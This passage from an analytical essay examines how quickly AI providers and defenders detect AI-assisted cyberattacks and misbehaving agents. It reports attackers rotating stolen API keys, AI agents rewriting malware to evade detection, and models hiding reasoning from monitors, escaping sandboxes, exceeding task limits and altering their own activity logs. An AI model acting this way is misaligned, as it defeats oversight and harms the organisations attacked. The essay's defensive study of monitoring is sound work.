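The reply is that developers had neglected to watch these tests properly and have since improved. There is some evidence for this. In September 2026, a monitor flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, as mentioned in the account of OpenAI's system. One case doesn't show that detection is now usually this fast, but it does show that delays of days are avoidable when a monitor is running and someone is on duty.

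### Containment without waiting for a person

When people are too slow, software can respond first through automatic containment, which suspends an account, cancels a key or disconnects a machine as soon as an alert fires and lets people check afterwards. The Sysdig attacker first requested the key to the bastion 21 seconds after first using a stolen AWS credential. No person could have stepped in that quickly, but software that cancelled both stolen credentials within those 21 seconds would have stopped the attacker from getting the key. Slower software could still have closed the bastion before the attacker logged in, more than three and a half minutes after that request.

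The drawback is that the software also acts on false alarms. A simple calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is correct, *H* the harm if the attack succeeds, and *q* the probability that the attack will pass its critical point while people are still checking. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong shutdown. If immediate containment works, it is worth acting at once when

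*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose one alert in ten is correct, a successful theft would cost $1 million, and the attack is so fast that waiting for a person to respond fails nine times in ten. Acting at once then prevents an average of $90,000 of harm per alert, which is worthwhile if a wrong shutdown costs less than $100,000. Locking one employee out for an hour costs far less than that, but taking a large shop's payment system offline on a busy Saturday may cost more.

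If the attack is slow and waiting fails only one time in twenty, the same calculation gives a limit of about $5,600, and for many systems it would be better to let a person check first. So faster attacks strengthen the argument for automation even if the monitor is no more accurate.

Some of the harm from false alarms is hard to measure in dollars. A hospital that loses access to patient records because of a false alarm may harm its patients. Attackers who learn what triggers an automatic shutdown can also cause one by imitating an attack, without having to break in. And if false alarms are frequent, staff will be tempted to turn the automatic response off.

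Defenders can lower *C* by choosing actions that are small and easy to undo, such as asking for a second proof of identity, freezing one session, or blocking large exports while leaving everything else running. The decoy experiment by Roh and colleagues moved suspicious visitors to an isolated copy of the application, so a mistaken redirection inconveniences one visitor and leaves the service up for the rest.

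But containment stops an attacker only if it covers every means of access the attacker has. Shutting down the notebook server in the Sysdig case would not have helped once the AWS credentials had been stolen from it. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates create new keys and sessions inside a victim's systems so that they keep their access after passwords are changed. A French-speaking activist in the same report tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back. In cases like these, an automatic response in the first minute is much more effective than a thorough one the next day, because the attacker has had less time to secure more access.

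### Attacks that no single provider can see

An AI company can catch attackers while they plan only if it sees enough of the plan. The GTG-1002 operators hid their plan by giving Claude small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work. An attacker can also spread those tasks across accounts, so that linking signals no longer helps.

In the earlier example, three independent signs are each ten times as common in attacks as in honest work. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, an account that shows all three signs has about a one in eleven chance of being hostile, which is well worth an investigator's time. If the attacker splits the same requests across three accounts so that each shows only one sign, the chance for each account falls to about one in a thousand, and the accounts are hard to tell from innocent ones. The provider can recover the stronger evidence only by discovering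 that the three accounts belong together.

Stolen access makes this harder still. Software developers connect their products to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, built a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for keys left in them by mistake. A second tool rotated requests among the working keys, so that the attack traffic mixed with the real customers' traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. It attacked 42 targets connected with European politics, including parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, and some of those records included people's political opinions.

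A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. Another criminal, GTG-50020, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then switched to them automatically mid-operation. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

These durations measure how long the attackers used the keys, not how long Anthropic took to detect them. Anthropic may have noticed earlier and watched for a while, or the owner may have cancelled a key before Anthropic acted. Even so, the break-ins happened during those weeks, so any warning came too late for the victims. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report, but that only describes how the operations ended.

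Banning accounts may not end an operation either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba wanted to copy Claude's abilities into its own models, not to break into networks. But intruders also use the market in stolen and fake accounts that supports such copying, and they buy keys from the same kinds of brokers.

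Attackers can also divide the work among several companies' models. GTG-50029 had agents compare findings from different AI models, and Anthropic can see only how Claude is used. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, AI companies can learn about the attack only from the victim, a decoy or a careless operator.

Better safeguards at one company can push attackers towards another. Researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when its safeguards hindered them, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model. Anthropic reports that they chose these because they considered the safeguards weaker. Criminals can choose models the same way. None of the network-intrusion cases Anthropic found involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, which may mean that the safeguards work,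 that attackers went elsewhere, or both.

The best reply to these arguments is that even if an attacker sends every request through a different account, the resulting logins and database queries all reach the same victim. The victim's monitoring can detect that someone is exporting every mailbox without identifying which model wrote the command. This protects organisations that keep good logs and have people to read them. For other organisations, the AI provider may be the only one watching for attacks.

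Providers also have an advantage with some kinds of attack, such as influence operations, which use fake people and news sites to sway opinion. Anthropic can see such a campaign while its operators are still writing the material. It removed the account behind about 70 fabricated news sites before they gained a real readership, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. Whether the warning came in time depends on whether we choose publication or a wide readership as the critical point.

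### Malware that recovers from being detected

An alert at one organisation usually helps others, so a warning that comes too late for the first victim may still come in time for the next. When a security company recognises a malicious program, it can send a description of it, called a signature, to all its customers, and the attacker then has to write something new.

A Russian-speaking espionage group has tried to remove that benefit. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to the state-backed hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the parts that had triggered detection, then rebuilt and retested the program until no product detected it. The new version then went to servers for victims' computers to download. Some of the group's programs also stopped security updates on infected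 machines so that new signatures would not arrive.

The group used this system in operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get past conventional detection faster than defenders can update it.

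Other attackers are targeting the monitors themselves. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, used Claude to look for flaws in a major product that companies install to detect intrusions, and found several previously unknown ones. An intruder who knew of such a flaw might be able to disable the product or use it to break in.

However, rewriting a program changes its code but not its purpose. The Russian group still had to log in to mailboxes and export them in bulk. Discussing the Sysdig intrusion, Clark likewise argues that defenders should watch for what an attacker is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database, because an agent composes new commands for each target. But these actions come late in an attack. Signatures can stop a program before it runs, whereas a monitor looking for bulk exports may raise an alert only when the data is already leaving.

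The repair system's reliance on Claude was also a weakness, because each rebuild passed through a service that Anthropic could monitor. This gave Anthropic a chance to find the group, but only after the group had got into many of its targets.

### Models that reveal less of their reasoning

Companies that monitor their own agents rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which can give the earliest warning. A monitor that reads an agent's plan to use someone else's password may be able to stop the agent before it logs in. But if the agent never writes the plan down, the first sign is the login, and by then much of the lead time is gone.

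AISI has been warning since May 2026 that AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), published that month, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this could happen. AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In December it published measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

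*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese press account of one experiment, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably plan some harmful actions without writing anything down, although an intrusion, unlike a mathematics problem, depends on information that the model can only get by acting.

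Models are also getting better at controlling what they do write. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks by telling models to change their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text), GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. AISI found a similar trend when it asked models to leave out particular content, but the models still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, these tests don't measure how often models hide their reasoning unprompted.

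Models seem to respond to being watched. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, it issued commands without writing any reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to flag.

AISI also tested a monitor that could see only actions. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while the monitor checked their commands. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The version AISI tested also lacked the safeguards of the released model. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not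 disclose, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so the decline in detection does not look perfectly steady.

In the same experiment, however, the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Serious attacks on well-defended networks also tend to be complicated, and an agent that has to reason at length will find it harder to keep its intentions out of what it writes. AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

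A model can also become harder to read and better behaved at the same time. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the drop could mean either that the model misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more.

In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though this was outside its assigned task. Clearer instructions about what was off limits reduced these attacks considerably. The model often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went past them, so a monitor reading the reasoning in those runs would have had evidence to act on.

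OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning stayed readable in those cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with it, according to 凤凰网科技. But in October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

The decline matters most for agents that exceed their task inside the company that built them, because their intention may appear only in their reasoning. When a person directs an attack, the provider can still read that person's requests, and the target can still record activity on its network. Developers also have other evidence about internal agents, including the model's internal activity, which OpenAI is exploring further as an alternative to reading the reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse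 by itself, and expects that monitors which rely only on actions or written reasoning may become less reliable.

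## The case that the public record cannot answer the question

Optimists and pessimists argue largely from the same published cases, which some critics think cannot support either conclusion. Companies publish accounts of the attacks they caught, seldom give all the relevant times, don't publish totals, and have an interest in how their accounts are received. Security researchers made several of these complaints about Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign. The evaluation group METR has raised related doubts after seeing evidence that is not public.

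### The attacks nobody caught

Combs writes in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation in its September 2026 report on misuse. That would be true of any report that covered only operations the company had found and stopped.

Suppose two AI companies each report that they stopped ten attacks in time during the same year. If attackers used the first company's models 12 times that year and the second company's 200 times, the first company stopped 83% of the attacks and the second stopped 5%, but their reports could look identical.

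The published cases probably also over-represent long campaigns, because monitors have more chances to notice them. GTG-1002 was detected because its activity was sustained. A group that did similar work for one afternoon and then stopped might never have appeared in a report.

Missed intrusions are sometimes discovered later. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its stored records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time, and two of the three never identified the break-in, according to the essay *The perilous state of frontier AI*.

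Even that search was incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

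This is unusually good evidence about one company's misses, and it is fairly reassuring about that kind of incident. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts and knew what trace to look for. A search for customers who pose as security testers would be much harder.

### Missing times and missing totals

Few published reports give the dates and times needed to calculate detection lead time. Anthropic dates its detection of GTG-1002 only to "mid-September 2025". Its report doesn't give the date of the first attack or the time of any successful theft or ban, so the alert could have come an hour before a particular theft or a week after it.

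OpenAI has begun to publish cases of misbehaviour by its models soon after finding them, sometimes before fully fixing the problem. Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the first six cases by date of discovery. In one, OpenAI found 27 task summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. Readers cannot tell from the discovery date how long the model had been doing this.

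OpenAI gave fuller timings for the September 2026 case in which a model reached the internet from its training environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* repeats the times to the alert and to the start of human review, both of which were short. OpenAI's account, which Rein (2026) cites in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, adds that the company ended the run 2.5 hours after the review began, though staff may have paused the model earlier. Anyone who knew only the first two times would think the whole response took minutes.

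The public record also lacks the totals needed to measure detection. Nobody knows how many attacks there were, including the missed ones, so we cannot work out a timely detection rate. We also cannot work out precision without the number of alerts, which a company could count but which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not routinely publish. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts don't provide either total, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to study.

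### What the companies have at stake

Anthropic described its September report as an account of how people tried to misuse Claude and "how we found and stopped them". A month later it filed to sell shares to the public, and companies can be sued for leaving important risks out of such filings. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

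Both descriptions can be true. Lawyers who draft such filings tend to include every risk they can think of, so the filing isn't evidence that misses are common. But the contrast shows how much a document's purpose can affect what a company puts in it.

The companies don't always benefit from a flattering story. Some critics accuse them of spreading panic to show how powerful their models are, which would give them a reason to exaggerate attacks. But the companies also disclose embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI conceded some early signals before the intrusion could have triggered an earlier response. A company's commercial interest is a reason to want the records behind its report, but it doesn't show that the report is wrong.

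### The dispute over GTG-1002

When Anthropic published its account of the campaign in November 2025, several security researchers objected that they couldn't check it. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote that the account contained no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that an organisation can look for in its own logs. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic gave no hint of why it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

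BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers and AI practitioners called Anthropic's account of the attacks "made up" or overstated. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers the argument over how much of the work the AI had done.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators of compromise privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the public. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks at all, though she shared some of the concerns about transparency.

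Klein's answer meets part of the complaint, since many defenders who could use the indicators may have them. It doesn't help outsiders check the timing. An organisation with the indicators could search its logs to find out when the agents first arrived and what they took. If a few of the targets published the arrival times, anyone could compare them with Anthropic's detection date. For now, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attribution, its count of victims or its estimate of how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic based that estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the data.

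Beaumont's point about existing detection tools matters more for early warning than the argument about autonomy does. If ordinary tools could detect these techniques, some of the targets may have noticed the agents before Anthropic did. Anthropic's report does not mention whether any did. So the best-known example of an AI company catching an autonomous attack doesn't establish that the company noticed it first.

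### What METR found when it looked inside

Outside reviewers with access to confidential evidence might be able to answer the question even if the public cannot. But METR's reviews suggest that some of that evidence is also weak.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "low", up from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic could probably mitigate much of the harm that misaligned models might otherwise cause. An appendix describes the monitoring Anthropic uses.

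Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

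A "low" rating is therefore poor evidence that the monitors work. If the rating is low because the models have limited capabilities, it might have been much the same with worse monitors, and that reason will weaken as the models improve. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

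METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also found the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about catastrophes, which are hard to miss, but much weaker evidence about quiet intrusions. The January incident that Anthropic discovered only in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

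Readers outside OpenAI are in a similar position. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

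### What databases and reporting laws ask for

Public incident databases mostly collect what has already been published, so they have the same gaps. *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* is an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It has an AI-generated summary and labels for details such as the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but no fields for onset, first alert or response time. It also treats a Google report on many attacks as a single incident, so the number of entries can't be used as a count of attacks.

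The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports under its entry for GTG-1002, but most of what the public knows about the campaign still comes from Anthropic. Coverage can also leave out details. For example, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* says Anthropic reported that the attack was ultimately prevented, although Anthropic had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The law can compel AI developers to report incidents, but California's SB 53 covers only some kinds. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways,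 so an ordinary theft of a customer database wouldn't qualify. A report has to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short description. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, these reports should include the incident's start and end dates, or best estimates, and the chain of events that led to it. This is closer to what we need, but dates are too coarse for an attack like the one Sysdig recorded, which was over in 69 minutes. The code also doesn't specifically require the time when a monitor first raised an alert.

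The rules on who has to report also have a gap. The Next Web points out that the Article 55 duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. A company that took six months to notice an intrusion and reported it the next morning would meet every one of them.

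### The few facts that would be enough

For each incident, a company would have to report only three things to make the calculation possible:

- when the first alert came, and who or what raised it (or that there was no alert)
- when the critical point passed, and which harm it refers to
- when the activity actually stopped

The first two give the detection lead time, and the third gives the response time. The company would also have to state how many incidents it knew of in the same period, including those that victims or outsiders found first, because otherwise it could report only its successes. Knowing when the activity began would help show how quickly the monitor worked, but it isn't needed to calculate the lead time.

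A statement such as "The alert came 50 minutes before the first data left, and we cut off access after 20" would be enough, without clock times or the names of victims.

### Secrecy and confidential reporting

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Once attackers read a list of indicators, they know which servers and tools to replace. A detailed account of what triggered a monitor also helps them avoid triggering it again. Victims may not want to reveal a break-in, especially while they are still fixing the vulnerability, and may stop cooperating with an AI company that exposes them.

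Companies may also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment was about the speed of AI research, not monitoring, but the same argument could arise over evidence about monitoring.

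These reasons are much stronger for indicators and detection methods than for durations. Publishing durations still carries some risk, because an attacker who learns that alerts usually take 15 minutes can try to finish in 10. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing broad ranges once a year or by pooling their figures.

Confidential reporting is another option. NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports since the 1970s, and it removes identifying details before sharing them. California's law already does some of this. It exempts incident reports from public records requests and calls for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. But the state doesn't ask for times, so the summaries can't include them.

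Independent reviewers could also examine the records privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but at least they know whether important evidence is missing.

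It is less clear whether reviewers can keep up. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would rather have them than not. Six people could probably take a sample of known incidents and check three timestamps for each against the logs. Finding incidents the company missed would be much more work.

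## How detection lead time is defined and scored

A reviewer who had those three times for every incident would still have to choose how to turn them into a score. The same monitor could look excellent or nearly useless depending on the method.

Two formulas do most of the work:

*L* = *t*(critical) − *t*(alert)

*M* = *L* − *R*

*L* is the detection lead time, *R* is the response time and *M* is the usable margin. In the hypothetical database theft described earlier, *M* was −20 minutes. The timely detection rate is the share of all incidents, including missed ones, in which *M* is above zero.

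Designers of physical alarm systems already think about lead time. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a set of US military design criteria, says that the time between detecting an intruder and the guards' response should be shorter than the time the intruder needs to do damage.

*R* should be the response time in that incident. A team that averages two hours may take 30 minutes on a Tuesday morning and eight hours on a Sunday night, and attackers can choose when to act.

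Security teams report dwell time or mean time to detect (the average time from onset to alert) more often than lead time. Both are easier to calculate because nobody has to decide when the harm became unavoidable. But without that point, we can't tell from either one whether the alert came in time to prevent the harm.

### Five incidents and several scores

Take five invented incidents at one company. All times are in hours.

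| Incident | Onset to alert | Lead time | Margin with a 2-hour response | Margin with a 30-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 48 | 46 | 47.5 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| D | 26 | −20 | −22 | −20.5 |
| E | no alert | none | none | none |

The mean time to detect is about 75 hours, but this average doesn't show how much time was left to act. A was the slowest detection but left the most time, because that attacker needed twelve days to reach anything valuable. The monitor caught C fastest, within five hours, but a team that needed two hours to respond would still have been too late.

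With a two-hour response, the company would stop only two of the five attacks, even though the mean lead time over the four detected attacks is 8.75 hours. A 30-minute response would stop three, raising the timely detection rate from 40% to 60% without any change to the monitor.

The mean is misleading partly because a single very early alert dominates it. Without A, it would be about −4 hours. It can also rise when the monitor gets worse. If the monitor missed D, the mean would rise to 18.3 hours. If the monitor improved by catching E, but 100 hours late, the mean would fall to −13 hours. The timely detection rate would stay the same in both cases, since neither alert came early enough to prevent the harm.

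### Moving the critical point

Suppose one reviewer sets the critical point in these incidents at the moment the attacker starts copying customer data. A second reviewer might choose the moment the attacker gained control of an administrator's account. If we assume this was five hours earlier in each case, the lead times become 43, 1, −4 and −25 hours, and with a two-hour response only the detection in A is timely. A third reviewer might choose the moment the last of the data leaves, three hours after the copying starts. The lead times are then 51, 9, 4 and −17 hours, and three detections are timely.

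The same alerts and response can score 20%, 40% or 60% depending on where the critical point is set, so that point has to be fixed beforehand.

Some definitions depend on a statistical threshold instead. Dhodapkar and Pishori (*SafetyDrift*, 2026) ran an AI agent through 40 simulated office and technical tasks and estimated how likely it was to go on to break a safety rule, for instance by emailing out confidential data. They call a state a "point of no return" if the agent has more than an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In research and communication tasks, the chance was 85.1% from a state of only "mild" risk. An 86% threshold would exclude that state and place the point of no return later.

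Differences between events can also change the lead-time score. IDA, a research institute that evaluated US tornado warnings, found that the reported lead time rises when a tornado lasts longer, even if the time between warning and touchdown stays the same. Likewise, a monitor that faces slow attackers will have longer lead times than an equally good one that faces fast attackers. Two companies' lead times are therefore comparable only if the companies face similar attacks.

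### Missed and unfinished incidents

A missed incident has no lead time. Leaving it out of the average makes the monitor look better than it is. Counting it as zero would give a mean of 7 hours in the example, but it would also score a complete miss as better than an alert 20 hours late. US forecasters have faced the same choice with tornado warnings. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* includes tornadoes that struck without warning in its average. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) instead uses the mean lead time for tornadoes with advance warning and the fraction of tornadoes that had such a warning. For the five incidents, these would be 18.3 hours and 60%. This is clearer, but it still ignores how long people take to respond.

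Incidents that the defenders stop are harder to score because nobody observes when the attacker would have reached the critical point. A company with a two-hour response would stop A and B. From its records, it could tell that each lead time was more than two hours, but not that they were 48 and 6 hours. It would have exact lead times only for C and D, with a mean of −9.5 hours. If its monitor always warned in time, it would have no exact lead times.

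Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that we know the value is above some limit but not by how much. We can still calculate the timely detection rate, because an attack that the defenders stopped before the critical point had a positive margin, whatever its size. The company can measure full lead times in exercises where it lets a simulated attack run to the end. However, some attackers would have failed or given up anyway, and stopping them still counts as a success.

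Other incidents are still open on the day of the review. If the company had a sixth incident in which the monitor had raised an alert but staff had not yet contained the attacker, a fair score would be a range from two in six to three in six. Leaving out open cases would bias the score, because slow attacks, which give defenders the most time, are more likely to still be open.

### An alarm that always rings is always early

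These formulas don't penalise false alarms. A monitor that had raised an alert every minute since January would score excellent lead times, because it would have alerted before every critical point this year, often months ahead, even though everyone would be ignoring it.

Less extreme versions of this are easy to mistake for skill. Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, compare detectors with a "monkey" that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random, with probability *a* at each step. The chance that it raises at least one alarm within *W* steps of an event's onset is

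1 − (1 − *a*)^*W*.

If the monkey has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each minute, it will detect 95% of attacks within an hour by chance. It will also raise about 72 false alarms a day. In one simulation, a statistical test did worse than the monkey at moderate false alarm rates. The test could partly distinguish events from normal data, but its alarms came in clusters, and several alarms for the same event count only once.

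In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori report that their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. But nearly all the violations happened in two of their four kinds of task, communication and data handling. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every such task, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in their full data set (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Its warnings would also have come earlier than the monitor's. These figures therefore don't show that the monitor learned anything beyond which kinds of task are risky, though it may have.

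*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a rule-based guard that looks for 847 suspicious patterns in what a coding agent does. The guard was tested on 216 simulated runs, half of which contained a violation such as stealing data or planting a backdoor. It flagged 86% of the runs with a violation, but also 78% of the clean runs. In the runs with a violation, its first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so it would look like an excellent early warning system if judged by lead time alone.

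The researchers therefore credit a detection only if the first alert comes at the first wrong step or up to three steps later. Of the guard's detections, 23% met this standard, compared with 24% for alerts at random times. A monitor using the language model GPT-4.1-mini met it in 89% of its detections and flagged only 5.6% of clean runs. The 23% and 89% figures exclude violations the monitors missed. Of all violations, the guard caught about 20% promptly and the language model about 85%.

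This score also measures delay from onset, so it doesn't measure whether harm was avoided. A delay of three steps may be too long if the first wrong step deletes a database. The score counts every alert before the first wrong step as a false alarm, which is fair in these simulations because the agents behave normally until then. But in a real intrusion, an alert during the attacker's preparations might be correct and very valuable.

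### Plotting speed against false alarms

A monitor can detect intruders sooner if it is allowed more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to report both detection speed and false alarms. Lane's *Filtering Techniques for Rapid User Classification* measures both by the average time until a monitor raises an alarm. This should be long for a legitimate user, where it is the time between false alarms, and short for an intruder, where it is the time to detection.

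In 1999, the computer scientists Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost introduced the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve to plot this trade-off. One problem they studied was detecting phone accounts that fraudsters had started to use. In *Activity Monitoring* (2001), Provost argues that the benefit of a correct alarm depends on when it comes, and that analysts should count false alarms per unit of time.

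*Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance* (Jiang, Cooper and Neill, 2009) explains how to draw an AMOC curve for systems that detect disease outbreaks. The system gives each day a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The analyst runs it on data without outbreaks to count the false alarms, then adds simulated outbreaks and records how long each takes to detect. This gives one point on the curve, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and mean detection time on the vertical. Repeating the process with other thresholds gives the rest of the curve.

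Which of two monitors is better can depend on how many false alarms the team can handle. In one of Jiang and colleagues' illustrations, one method detects outbreaks sooner than another if users tolerate fewer than six false alarms a year, but later if they tolerate more.

Missed events again need a scoring rule. Jiang and colleagues score a missed outbreak as a delay equal to the outbreak's length, plus an optional penalty. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) uses the length alone, so a miss scores barely worse than a detection on the last day. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) plots missed alarms on a separate graph. This is a better model for attacks because a high miss rate stays visible even when the average delay is low.

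AMOC curves normally plot delay from onset. For hostile AI activity, we could instead plot the timely detection rate for a stated response time. The curve would then show what share of attacks a team could stop if it accepted, say, ten false alarms a day.

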